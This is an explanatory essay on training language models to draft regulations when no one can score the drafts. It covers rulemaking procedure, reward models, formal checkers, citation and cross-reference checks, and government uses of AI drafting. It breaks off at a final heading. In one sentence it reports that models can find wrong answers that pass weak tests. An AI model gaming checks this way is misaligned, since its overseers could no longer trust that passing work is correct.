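# Training AI to help draft regulations when no one can score the drafts

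## What does drafting a regulation involve, and why can no one score the result?

A regulation, or rule, is a binding legal text that a government agency issues under powers a statute gives it. Statutes tend to set goals and limits, and regulations fill in the details, such as what a lender must print on a loan form or how soon a company must report an accident. In the United States, a valid rule binds the public and the courts as fully as an act of Congress does, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026).

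Agencies have begun to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in this work. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, mentions reports that the Department of Transportation has been planning to have Google's Gemini write proposed rules. Models already write fluent regulatory prose, but getting them to write good regulations is harder. A standard way to improve a model is to score its work many thousands of times and train it towards higher scores, but there is no agreed way to score a regulation.

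### The path of a US rule

Every rule starts from a statute in which Congress gives an agency authority over some field, largely because the agency has technical expertise that legislators lack. Sometimes the statute requires a particular rule by a particular date. More often, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), the agency surveys its field and picks its own priorities, prompted by accidents, petitions, lawsuits or a presidential directive.

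Agency staff then write a proposed rule. If the proposal is "significant", it goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews rules for the White House. OIRA defines a rule as economically significant if it will affect the economy by $100 million or more a year or materially harm a sector, jobs, public health or any of several other listed interests. The agency must produce a cost-benefit analysis for those rules. OIRA examines the analysis, collects the views of other departments and checks that the rule fits the President's policy preferences. An executive order of February 2025 extended the review to independent agencies. Ballotpedia's *Noteworthy federal agency rules* tracks those agencies' rules.

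After that, the agency publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily legal journal, and anyone may send in comments, usually for 30 to 60 days. The agency reads the comments, revises the text, sends the rule back to OIRA if it is significant, and publishes a final version with its responses to the comments. This procedure is called notice and comment, and it is the default under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The Office of the Federal Register warns that an agency must base its decision on the whole record of comments, data and expert opinion, not on the number of comments for and against. An agency can go straight to a final rule in an emergency or where comment would be pointless.

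A person or company that the rule injures can then challenge it in federal court. One ground is that the statute never authorised the rule. Since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* in 2024, judges decide that question themselves and no longer defer to the agency's reading of the statute. Another ground is that the agency reasoned badly, which courts assess under arbitrary-and-capricious review. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) takes the standard from the Supreme Court case *State Farm*. A rule fails if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a result too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of view. A rule can also fail because the agency did not answer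 a significant comment.

In this review, the court considers only the reasons the agency gave and may not supply better ones. It is also "not to substitute its judgment for that of the agency", so judges can uphold a rule they would not have written.

### Binding text and preamble

A rule document opens with a preamble, which explains and justifies the rule. The federal formatting regulation, eCFR's *Preamble requirements*, calls for the agency's name, the type of action, a summary in simple language, dates, addresses and a contact, followed by "supplementary information", where the agency can give background and, in a final rule, respond to comments. The preamble must inform a reader "who is not an expert in the subject area".

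The regulatory text follows the preamble and consists of edits to the Code of Federal Regulations, the collection of federal rules. Each amendment begins with an instruction to add, revise or remove something. Only this text is binding. The preamble is compulsory, but the legal director of the Office of the Federal Register wrote in an email that it is "not a prescriptive part of the document" (Bunk, 2013, *The role of a preamble in an IBR*). It never enters the Code, and according to the *Glossary of Regulatory Jargon*, nobody can enforce it. However, courts look there for the agency's reasons, so a court can strike down an otherwise sound rule because its preamble explains too little.

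Most of the words in a draft regulation go into the explanation that accompanies the rule. The federal pipeline safety agency issued a final rule (PHMSA, 2017) that, among other things, gave operators one hour to report an accident. The time limit takes up a phrase, but the agency also had to supply an executive summary, an account of costs and benefits, the history of the proposal, a section on its advisory committee and an analysis of comments under eleven headings.

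A bill is a proposed statute, and it becomes law because legislators vote for it. Federal training slides on the FDLP website explain that statutes set broad social and economic goals, while regulations prescribe specific requirements to meet them. An agency writing a regulation has to show its reasoning, whereas Congress owes no court a written explanation for a statute. A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, observes that writing out cogent reasons is slow work for people, but language models can generate that kind of prose quickly. That speed is much of the appeal of using them to draft regulations.

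Writing prose is only part of drafting a regulation. Silver, in *AI for Federal Rulemaking*, distinguishes "rulewriting" from "rulemaking". Silver spent more than twelve years at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and helped write its 2013 rule on how lenders pay loan officers. That rule took seven attorneys and economists more than a year of nearly full-time work. Such a team spends much of its time arguing with the agency's leadership about options, with other offices about side effects, and with outside groups about what they would accept. Some of the knowledge used in those arguments is never written down, so a model that learns from documents has no access to it.

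### An invented rule

Take an example, which is invented. An official at a pipeline regulator asks for a rule that will get the agency prompt word of leaks. The draft that comes back contains this sentence:

> A pipeline operator must report a leak within 24 hours of discovery.

The real US rule for gas pipelines, in eCFR's *Transportation of Natural and Other Gas by Pipeline*, is more detailed. An operator must give notice of an "incident" at the earliest practicable moment, and no later than one hour after "confirmed discovery". Confirmed discovery is the point at which the operator can reasonably determine that a reportable event has occurred, even if only from a preliminary evaluation. A release of gas is an incident if it kills someone or puts them in hospital, does at least $122,000 of damage (a figure the agency adjusts for inflation) or loses three million cubic feet of gas. An operator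 must also report any other event that it judges significant. It must telephone a specified office, provide a listed set of details and give an update within 48 hours.

An earlier version of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), required notice "at the earliest practicable moment following discovery" but gave no number of hours. The one-hour limit came from Congress, in a pipeline safety act that President Obama signed in January 2012.

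### Imitation and reward

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual next step, in which engineers train the model to imitate good answers that people have written. For regulations, they can use the decades of published rules in the Federal Register. Imitation teaches format and tone well, but it gives the model no way to tell a sound rule from a poor one in the same format. Ascher points out that models can also pick up the errors and biases in the writing they learn from.

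The next stage uses a reward. The model writes an answer, something assigns it a number, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely in future. For ordinary conversation the number comes from a second model, which has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. A common formula for those choices, the Bradley–Terry model, says that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

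P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r is the score. Equal scores give a probability of one half; a one-point lead gives about 73 per cent. Only the difference between scores enters the formula. Add ten points to every answer and nothing changes, so comparisons of this sort can rank a pile of drafts without ever showing that one of them is fit to publish.

Code and mathematics can be scored more reliably. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and a checker accepts or rejects each step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. The reward can then come directly from the check, without a second model predicting what people would prefer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the fields where this works: mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions with a database to consult, and games with a winner. Even in these fields, a model can sometimes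 find a wrong answer that passes, for instance by exploiting weak tests.

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that training a drafting model on checkable problems may help it draft regulations, but only to a limited extent. The researchers trained copies of one small model on 5,000 prompts each, including one copy on competition maths with an automatic checker and another on open-ended chat requests scored by a learned reward model. On a standard maths test, the maths copy scored 79.8 per cent and the chat copy 79.2. On a benchmark of open-ended conversation, where the original model scored 4.3, the maths copy reached 29.9 and the chat copy 61.2. A further model, trained with a checker on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, reached only 30.3. Another language model judged the conversations, and chat is not law, so I would not expect the same gap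 for regulations. But the likely cause of the gap, that a checker comparing final answers gives no credit for anything else in the text, applies to regulations too.

Open-ended work has no single final answer to compare a draft against. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes such tasks as ones where several responses can all be valid while each satisfies only part of the request. For example, two agencies could write quite different leak-reporting rules that are both lawful.

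Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, think law can have its own proof checker. A language model would translate legal text into a formal language, and a small, separate program would check the translation. The model would earn full reward if the translation passes every check, partial reward if it is well formed but breaks a stated constraint, and none if it is malformed. This could work well for deadlines, tax computations, eligibility rules and cross-references. Similar formalisation has already exposed a bug in the software that computes French family benefits. But the design is a proposal that Heydari and Leowald have not yet benchmarked, and they concede that a translation with no internal errors can still encode the wrong rule.

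Heydari and Leowald also address open texture, the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's point that general words have a settled core and a doubtful fringe. A ban on vehicles in the park covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers a toy car or a tank on a war memorial. They reply that precedent shrinks the fringe. Once a court has held that a moped is a vehicle because it is fast enough to endanger pedestrians, a motorised scooter with the same feature also counts. That seems right for words that courts have already interpreted, but a new rule often introduces words that no court has. Given a time of discovery, a formal checker could compute the invented rule's deadline to the minute, but it could not determine what counts as discovery or why the limit should be 24 hours rather than one.

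### Four qualities of a draft

"Good" covers at least four things in a draft regulation, and they differ in how far anyone can check them.

Correct form is easy to check. The Office of the Federal Register's *Document Drafting Handbook* (2017) sets out headings, preamble requirements and editorial conventions, and includes a checklist for proposed rules. Software can check a draft against most of these requirements, such as whether the required parts are present and in order, and whether an amendment names a section that exists.

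Legal and factual accuracy can be checked only in part. The invented sentence, for example, may conflict with real US law. The act that Obama signed caps the reporting time for pipeline accidents and incidents at one hour after confirmed discovery, so a rule allowing 24 hours for those would violate the statute. There is no conflict if "leak" means only the smaller releases that fall below the incident thresholds, but the draft does not define "leak". Ascher describes how quickly this sort of checking grows, since a lawyer can confirm that a rule fits the holding of one case but would struggle to confirm a model's claim that it fits all relevant precedent.

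A well-written draft can still be legally inaccurate. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) tested four small, cheap models on contract clauses and found them much better at the style and structure of legal drafting than at its substance. A polished clause could lack one consumer-law safeguard or one exception for compelled disclosure, and an average score across several criteria would hide the omission. Because the study covered only small models writing contracts, its error rates are weak evidence about the strongest models or about regulations. But averages can hide such omissions in any scheme that scores form and legal substance together.

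A draft must also be faithful to what the official asked for. This is easy to check when the instruction is explicit. If the official had specified 24 hours, a word search would be enough. But the official asked for "prompt word of leaks", which leaves open whether 24 hours is prompt and whether a two-person rural gas utility should get longer. The drafter must either fill these gaps or flag them. Only the official can say what he or she wanted, and the official may not have decided.

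A draft's merit as policy is the hardest thing to score. Judging it partly means predicting how much sooner operators would report, how many injuries that would prevent, and what compliance would cost. PHMSA, the expert agency for this industry, estimated that the whole package in its 2017 rule would cost $0.6 million a year in compliance, before some savings. It expected faster reporting to improve safety, but said data limitations kept it from quantifying the annual benefits as readily. Even if it had found every number, people with different values would still disagree in good faith about how much operators and their customers should pay for a small reduction in danger to the neighbours.

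### Two reviewers, one sentence

Give the invented sentence to two competent reviewers, also invented, and ask each for a mark out of ten.

The first reviewer, who spent a career inspecting pipelines, gives it a four. The reviewer thinks a day is far too long when gas is drifting towards houses. Worse, "discovery" is undefined, so an operator whose alarm has gone off can claim to have discovered nothing until its crew reaches the site. The reviewer wants a one-hour limit and a definition that starts the clock at the first credible sign.

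The second has spent years helping small utilities comply with federal rules and gives it an eight, because twenty-four hours gives an operator time to find out what happened before reporting it, so the agency gets fewer false alarms. The plain word "discovery" also covers every way a leak might be found, and a manager with no lawyer can understand the sentence on first reading.

Both reviewers would mark the draft down for not saying whom to notify, and fixing that would raise both marks a little. Adding the inspector's definition of discovery would raise the inspector's mark and lower the other reviewer's. The average is six, before and perhaps after, but it describes neither reviewer's opinion. More reviewers would not settle the disagreement by finding a mistake, because neither reviewer has made one. A company that trained a model on the inspector's marks would get drafts with short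 deadlines, while one that used the other reviewer's marks would get long deadlines. Either company could report that its model had become better at drafting.

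## How are governments using AI to draft law, and who checks the drafts?

Governments started using language models to draft law before anyone had settled how to score the drafts. In practice, a person reads each draft and decides whether it is good enough. How much protection this gives depends on what the reader knows and how many other drafts they have to review.

Much of the known AI use in US agencies supports rulemaking without drafting the rules themselves. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to process public comments, and several other agencies are using or testing AI for the same task, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. The Treasury has gone further, reporting a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts regulatory documents. Elon Musk's Department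 of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had the largest plans. A leaked 2025 presentation proposed using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations, with a program writing the documents and attorneys editing them. DOGE expected to send a very large number of actions to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), but a later post on Notice & Comment reported that this had "yet to materialize".

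### The Transportation Department

In December 2025, more than 100 Department of Transportation employees, including division heads, senior lawyers and rulemaking staff, watched a demonstration of the department's version of Google's Gemini. ProPublica reconstructed the event the following month from department records and interviews with six staff members. The presenter asked the audience for a topic the department might have to regulate, typed in some keywords, and got back a document that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One staff member recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, so Gemini had apparently written the preamble but not the rule itself.

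That was one person's memory of one attempt, made from a few keywords with a model that is now a year old, so it is poor evidence of what Gemini can draft today. The presenter's remarks are more informative about the plan. Attendees recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing regulations, that staff would do the rest and catch any invented facts, and that most of a preamble is "word salad" anyway. But a court will look to the preamble for the agency's reasons.

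At a January meeting, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, set a target of 30 days for taking a rule from idea to a complete draft ready for OIRA, according to notes ProPublica obtained. Producing the draft with Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes of that time. "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ," Zerzan said. "We want good enough."

Accepting a "good enough" draft can be defended, because many rules are minor and a proposed rule still has to go through public comment before it binds anyone. But somebody has to decide whether a draft is good enough, and the notes, as reported, contain two time limits and no test of quality. For comparison, Silver's loan-officer rule took seven people more than a year.

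The department also has fewer people to make these decisions. Since President Trump returned to office, it has had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys. Its rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals. One employee understood the presenter's vision as having staff "proofread this machine product". Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules. Zerzan called the department "the point of the spear" of a wider federal effort, but two administration technology officials told ProPublica they doubted that, and one attributed the claim to marketing.

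ProPublica also learned from a staff member briefed on the matter that the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule, which was unpublished at the time. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* lists at least six proposals issued since then, between early July and mid-September 2026, on subjects that include airline medical kits and flying firefighters to wildfires. The list gives each proposal's title, publication date and comment deadline but not who or what drafted it, so commenters can't tell from the list whether any of the six is the AI-drafted rule.

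An AI policy from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate the results when staff use AI for a "final DOT action document". The policy is dated 26 August 2026 and signed by the Secretary, but its effective date is still the placeholder "JULY XX, 2026", an error that human review did not catch. The review clause sets no minimum time for the work and does not explain what validating a draft involves. It also may not cover the proposed rules that the department wants Gemini to write, because lawyers do not normally treat a proposed rule as final agency action. The policy calls for human oversight at every phase of an AI system's life, but that is a much vaguer duty than validating a particular document.

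The policy also requires the department to destroy prompts and outputs after seven days, unless someone has filed them as official records. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that the National Archives, which sets the government's record-keeping rules, has advised agencies that they need not keep the products of AI used for "personal convenience". Missing records make review harder. Jordan Ascher, policy counsel at the group Governing for Impact, wants reviewers to see the prompts along with the draft, because models tend to give the answer that a prompt favours. On a 30-day timetable, a lawyer who first opens a draft in the second week could find that the prompts have already been deleted.

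### The House drafting office

The Office of the Legislative Counsel, a nonpartisan group of specialist lawyers, checks bills in the House of Representatives and turns members' ideas into statutory text. Its head, Warren Burke, reported in his annual request for funding (*Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, 2025) that the office prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments in the two-year Congress that ended in January 2025. That is nearly three bills for every one that members introduced. The office had 68 attorneys in the second year, or roughly 760 documents per attorney over the two years. Some amendments are only a line or two long, but the 2025 defence bill was 1,008 pages when it came out of committee.

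The office has hired quickly and become less experienced as a result. In 2018 it had 47 attorneys with an average of 15.5 years' experience. By April 2025 it had 73, with an average of 12.1 years, and the share with 30 years or more had fallen from 19 per cent to 9. Burke described a "training bottleneck": the attorneys who know an area of law best must also teach newcomers, so working on a backlog leaves them less time for training.

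In 2026 Owen Dahlkamp of Politico reported that congressional staff and outside groups were sending the House office that writes laws bills they had drafted with Claude and ChatGPT. He spoke to eight current and former officials who had worked in or with the office. One, who had advised it on AI, said its lawyers spend longer fixing an AI-drafted bill than they would writing it from scratch. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* cites both that claim and Burke's testimony of March 2026. By then the office had 78 attorneys, 58 per cent of whom had served less than ten years.

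The claim about repair time is one anonymous person's estimate, and nobody seems to have timed the work. Burke wrote more cautiously that "we are bracing for AI to expand our workload", and that text from outside the office, whether a human or a computer wrote it, often takes significantly longer to review and revise. So the office had trouble with other people's drafts before chatbots. Chatbots let far more people produce such drafts, and those drafts will look more polished than amateurs' drafts used to.

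The office's own counts do not yet show a large overall increase in requests. Politico cited a 72 per cent rise, from 3,271 to 5,623, but that covers only the first 60 days of the current Congress. Over the first 13 months, requests rose 5.7 per cent, from 21,979 to 23,239. If both figures count the same thing, requests after the first 60 days fell by about 6 per cent, from 18,708 in the previous Congress to 17,616 in this one. Members may have sent in their requests earlier. If AI is straining the office, the strain must come mostly from the time each request takes, which the published figures do not measure.

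The officials described specific mistakes that AI makes. Wade Ballou, who ran the office from 2016 to 2024, said it struggles to tell whether money should be provided as a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. A bill's sponsor who wants to "give families $1,000" may never have considered the difference. A $1,000 credit cuts a family's tax bill by $1,000, while a deduction of the same size cuts only its taxable income, which saves $220 for a family taxed at 22 per cent and nothing for one that owes no income tax. A second mistake is to define "state" as the 50 states, which can exclude Washington, DC and tribal nations from a programme. A third is to cite the wrong section of existing law, which Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the office, compared to introducing "thousands of bugs into our legal system".

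An experienced drafter will notice each of these, but not every bill now gets one. In a 2025 statement, Burke announced a new "formatting only" track, which lets a congressional office submit finished text to be laid out correctly without legal review. Burke sensibly explained that not every client wants full review, and that the track frees the lawyers to concentrate on those who do. But a member whose chatbot has produced text that already reads like law can also use the track, and may see little need for a lawyer.

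The office's own access to AI is limited. Some of its staff are evaluating Microsoft Copilot, mainly to see whether it speeds up tasks such as legal research. The office also has the Comparative Print Suite, a program that shows how a bill would change the US Code and returns an error when it cannot place a change with confidence. Charlotte Lee, who helped design it, told Politico there was "a complete incongruency" in letting members and interest groups write with AI while the lawyers who check their work cannot use commercial tools.

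### Legislators with chatbots

Few legislators say publicly that they draft with AI. Four congressional staff members told Politico the practice was becoming routine in the House, and one said people who do it tend to keep quiet because it still feels taboo. Representative Anna Paulina Luna spoke publicly about AI use in June 2026, after she was criticized for an amendment summary generated with Claude. She said the amendment itself was not AI-written, most staff use AI, and her own staff had instructions to double-check. Politico found no case of either chamber voting on a bill written entirely by AI.

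Some groups publicize their use of AI. In January 2026 the Republican Study Committee, a conservative group in the House, released a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts that it had prepared with a tool nicknamed the "Byrd Bot". According to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026), the group built the tool to generate legislation that complies with the Byrd Rule, which requires every provision of certain budget bills to affect the budget. Those bills need only a simple majority in the Senate. The Senate parliamentarian, who has no stake in the tool's success, provides an outside check by advising whether a provision complies, but does not assess the merits of the cuts.

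Private companies also sell drafting tools. FiscalNote's PolicyNote tracks bills, helps draft them and forecasts their chances of passing. FiscalNote says it has clients in all three branches of the federal government but has not disclosed which bodies use PolicyNote. Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* found no regulation that limits the use of AI to write laws or requires a human to draft them.

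In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, asked ChatGPT for an ordinance to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. The council passed it unanimously, and it became law. Rosário revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had drafted it, and told the Associated Press that the proposal would never have reached a vote if he had said so earlier. The other councillors had a chance to check the text, but they didn't know of any reason to read it differently from a colleague's. The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, announced its plans in advance. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to bring AI into lawmaking, which the government said could make the process up to 70 per cent faster. That figure was a forecast of speed, not of the quality of the resulting laws.

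### When checking costs as much as writing

Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* advises agencies not to use a model's output where verifying it would take about as much effort as doing the underlying analysis, or more. It follows that an agency should generate no more text than its staff have time to review. Ascher also recommends closer review where a mistake could do more harm, and extra checks by senior staff where a model has shaped the substance of a rule.

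If Politico's adviser is right, AI drafting in the House fails this test. It continues because the people who save time are not the people who lose it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a House lawyer would need six hours to write a bill from a one-page description of the policy. A member's aide instead gets a full text from a chatbot in ten minutes, and the lawyer needs seven hours to check and repair it. The drafting office has lost an hour, but the aide has saved most of the afternoon that writing the description might have taken, and will do the same next week. Ascher wrote the rule for agencies, where the same management can see both the time lost and the time saved. In Congress, each member runs a separate office, and the Legislative Counsel cannot tell any of them to stop sending AI drafts.

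The Transportation Department could choose to apply the rule. Gemini's 20-minute draft saves typing, which was never the slow part of writing a rule like Silver's. To verify a finished preamble properly, a reviewer would have to check whether the agency had considered the serious alternatives and whether the evidence supports its choice. That means redoing much of the analysis with a confidently worded answer already on the page. Ascher warns of "automation bias", people's tendency to defer to a machine's polished output. A 30-day limit makes the problem worse because it sets the time for checking before anyone knows how much checking the draft needs.

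The rule is easiest to follow when the output is narrow. A lawyer can look up a citation in a minute or two, for example. The Comparative Print Suite works well because it flags the changes it cannot place, so staff know where to focus.

It is less clear how to check outputs that a model produces repeatedly and that each take a lot of work to verify. Ascher's example is a summary of thousands of public comments, which staff could check fully only by reading the comments themselves. He suggests testing the model on past rulemakings, where the agency can compare the results with its own analysis, and then checking a sample of each new summary. Staff would then rely on the model's track record instead of checking every output in full. As models improve, reviewers could likewise read fewer drafts closely because earlier ones had proved sound. But someone would first have to judge whether those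 earlier drafts were good, and that judgement is lacking for regulations.

### Arguments for and against

Supporters of AI drafting can point to a shortage of help for lawmakers. Noveck (2025) told a House hearing that congressional committee staffs are about 40 per cent smaller than in 1980, and that the research and budget agencies that advise Congress have lost 45 per cent of their in-house expertise since the mid-1970s. Noveck added that the *Loper Bright* decision has shifted responsibility for some of the most complex regulation from agency specialists to congressional offices. FedScoop reported that Representative Joe Morelle, the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees House operations, was unsure that drafting quickly with AI is good, "but that's the world we're living in". He was speaking at a hearing on the Congressional Research Service, which plans to test five AI models.

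Human drafting isn't a high standard for comparison either. Outside groups supplied Congress with bill text long before chatbots existed, and congressional staff confused tax credits with deductions without using AI. A small advocacy group with a chatbot can now produce a bill that once required a lobbying firm, which some will consider a gain even if the House lawyers do not.

The consumer group Public Citizen, by contrast, opposes any federal use of AI in rulemaking, a position Skerry (2026) sets out while conceding that agencies already use it. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* objects that the Transportation Department would be handing over the policy decision along with the writing. Part of its evidence is weak, because the prediction it quotes, that people will end up monitoring "AI-to-AI interactions", came from a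 cybersecurity official on a panel about adopting AI in general. The demonstration is better evidence, because Gemini received a topic but no policy, so any policy in its draft came from Gemini. Staff who correct the draft's errors still haven't chosen the policy, and may find it hard to explain to a court why the agency chose it. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports the same worry, that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

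The other main objection concerns skill. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, says, "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." Drafters learn by drafting, and junior staff who only correct a model's text may not become expert reviewers. The House office was already short of expert reviewers before chatbots came into use.

TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* traces that shortage back several decades. For much of the postwar period, one House lawyer, Ward Hussey, was the principal drafter of tax law. Members and their staff first agreed on a policy in outline. Hussey then questioned the staff about what they meant, the consequences and the alternatives before anyone wrote statutory language. In the mid-1990s the House tax committee began to require statutory text before its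 drafting sessions, and control over the wording spread to more people, many of them more partisan. On this account, using a chatbot to turn an idea straight into a bill completes a change that was already well under way.

The same post suggests using the model earlier, as one participant in a back-and-forth over the policy. Ascher's rule is easiest to meet at this stage because the official doesn't have to verify a question and can just answer or ignore it. With the invented leak rule, the official would first answer the model's questions about what counts as discovery, whom the operator should call and whether a two-person utility gets longer, and the model would start drafting only after that.

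## Which errors in a draft can be caught without judging the policy?

The two invented reviewers of the leak rule, who disagreed about whether 24 hours was too long, would still agree that a draft is defective if it cites a study or amends a section that does not exist. People can recognise such errors without agreeing on the policy, and a program can catch some of them on its own. That makes them the obvious place to look for a training signal, but some checks are far more reliable than others.

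### Citations

Checking a citation takes two steps. First, a program looks up the source, such as a regulation in the federal code, a case in a court database, or an article by its title. If nothing matches, the drafter probably invented or garbled the citation. If the program finds the source, a person or a model reads it and compares it with the sentence that relies on it.

Looking up every citation would have exposed the invented sources in South Africa's draft national policy on AI. The government published the draft in April 2026 and withdrew it 17 days later because it cited fake research, according to *Five Times AI Hallucinations Embarrassed Governments* (Bhattacharya, 2026). iAfrica reports that the civil rights group Article One had counted at least six invented sources among the 67 in the bibliography. One person could have looked up all 67 in a day or two. In the United States,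 a Make America Healthy Again report on children's health, which the Trump administration released in May 2025, also cited studies that do not exist. Neither document was a regulation, but the preamble to a regulation relies on evidence in the same way. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of legal benchmarks, lists invented legal content among the problems that nobody had yet evaluated systematically.

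A test on state law suggests that the second step is harder. Each year about half a dozen lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend roughly six months comparing the states' unemployment insurance laws, and publish the results as 200 pages of tables. In *AI for Statutory Simplification*, Hariri and Ho (2025) turned the tables into 3,700 questions with known answers. They wanted to test the kind of reading that governments already use AI for. Ohio says it has cut five million words from its code with the help of an AI tool, and the federal health department has used AI to look for outdated regulations.

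Hariri and Ho asked five models yes-or-no questions, such as whether Alaska defines "employer" differently from the federal statute. Without access to the laws, the models they tried averaged 54 per cent, hardly better than guessing. When the models could search the state codes, the best combination of model and search method reached 72 per cent. Hariri and Ho checked 30 answers by hand. The model had cited the right provision in 73 per cent of them, but about one in five of those answers was still wrong. In one case, a model gave the threshold for counting as an employer as 20 days in Colorado and 20 weeks in the federal statute, although the two provisions use almost the same words.

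These were mostly small models from 2024, so today's best models should have much lower error rates. But a model can still cite a real provision and misread it, and a lookup will not catch that.

### Cross-references, definitions and amendments

A cross-reference check extracts every phrase such as "under section 191.5" and looks for that section in the current code or in the draft. It catches references to provisions that an agency has moved or repealed. It can miss a reference to the wrong provision if that provision exists. For example, an editor may insert a paragraph so that the old (c) becomes (d), while the text elsewhere still cites (c). A program can compare the words around the reference with the cited provision's heading, but the result is only a guess.

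A program can check defined terms by listing each definition and every place the term appears. It can then report a term that the draft defines but never uses, or a near-synonym, such as "accident" in a rule that defines "incident". It cannot determine whether the drafter intended a different meaning. For the leak sentence, it would report that the draft does not define "leak", "discovery" or "hours", so someone still has to decide which undefined words matter.

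A program can check an amending instruction by carrying it out on the current text. For example, an instruction to remove "one hour" from a paragraph and add "24 hours" in its place will fail if "one hour" does not appear there or appears twice. The House drafting office's Comparative Print Suite carries out amending instructions in bills. Someone should still read the result, because the new words may not fit the sentence around them, and another rule may change the same paragraph before this one takes effect.

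### Legal authority and conflicting duties

A program can confirm that the statute an agency cites as its authority exists, is in force and names the right agency. It can also search the statute for explicit limits, such as the one-hour cap that the 24-hour leak rule may break. It is much harder to determine whether a general power to set safety standards covers a particular new duty. A program can't look up the answer to such a question, which lawyers argue and courts settle, but a model's opinion may help a lawyer prepare.

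To find conflicting duties, a drafter or a model first breaks the text into entries that record who must do what, by when and under what conditions. Most of the difficulty is in making these entries accurate. A program then compares the entries in pairs. A rule with 40 duties has 780 pairs, which is too many for most people to check carefully but easy for a computer. If one paragraph required an operator to update its report within 48 hours, and another forbade changes to the report until an investigation closed, the program would flag the conflict.

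Asking a language model to find contradictions directly avoids that work but can produce many false alarms. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) ran several combinations of model and prompt over ten companies' privacy policies. Together they flagged 120 possible contradictions, and the researchers confirmed 18. No confirmed contradiction was flagged by every combination, so a drafter who ran only one would probably miss some. An agency lawyer might be willing to check 120 flags to find 18 real errors, but using the same flags as a training penalty would mostly punish a model for mistakes it had not made.

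Researchers can measure a contradiction checker's error rates with less work by planting the contradictions themselves, because they then know the right answers. *LegalWiz* (2025) generates legal documents with contradictions within one document or between two. An agency could plant contradictions in its own past rules to test a checker before relying on it for new ones.

### Rules as code

A more demanding approach is to write the rule as a program, so that anyone can enter the facts of a case and get back a deadline or an amount of tax. The coder has to settle every condition that the prose leaves open, and often discovers gaps in the process. Catala, a programming language for statutes, follows the structure of tax law, in which general rules have exceptions. Where two provisions might conflict, the coder must state which one takes priority.

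Computer checks can find ambiguities like the one in section 121 of the US tax code, which lets people who sell their home keep some of the gain tax-free. A married couple can exclude up to $500,000 if they meet certain conditions. Otherwise, they add up their individual limits of up to $250,000 each. If they have to sell early, for example because of a new job, they get a reduced version of the "applicable" limit, but the statute does not specify which limit that is. The legal scholar Sarah Lawsky identified this problem, coded two readings of the section, and used a theorem prover, a program that searches for logical conflicts, to find facts on which they give different answers.

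*LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025) tested whether a language model could detect the same problem. In its example, a husband has lived in his house since 1996, his wife joins him in January 1999, and they sell a year later because her job has moved. The paper gives the competing answers as $500,000 and $375,000 (the husband's full limit plus half of the wife's). OpenAI's GPT-4o detected the inconsistency with only one of three prompting strategies. When the researchers used language models to help translate the section into Prolog, a logic programming language, the resulting program detected it every time.

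The comparison makes the program look better than it is, because the researchers already knew about the conflict and coded both readings on purpose. (A Treasury regulation settles the conflict for taxpayers by telling couples to add their separate limits.) Code reliably shows where two readings diverge, but someone has to think of the second reading and translate the law into code accurately. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) exposed a loophole by simulating what taxpayers could do under coded rules. It identified translation as the main bottleneck, because even the larger language models did not do it well enough.

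### Five leaks

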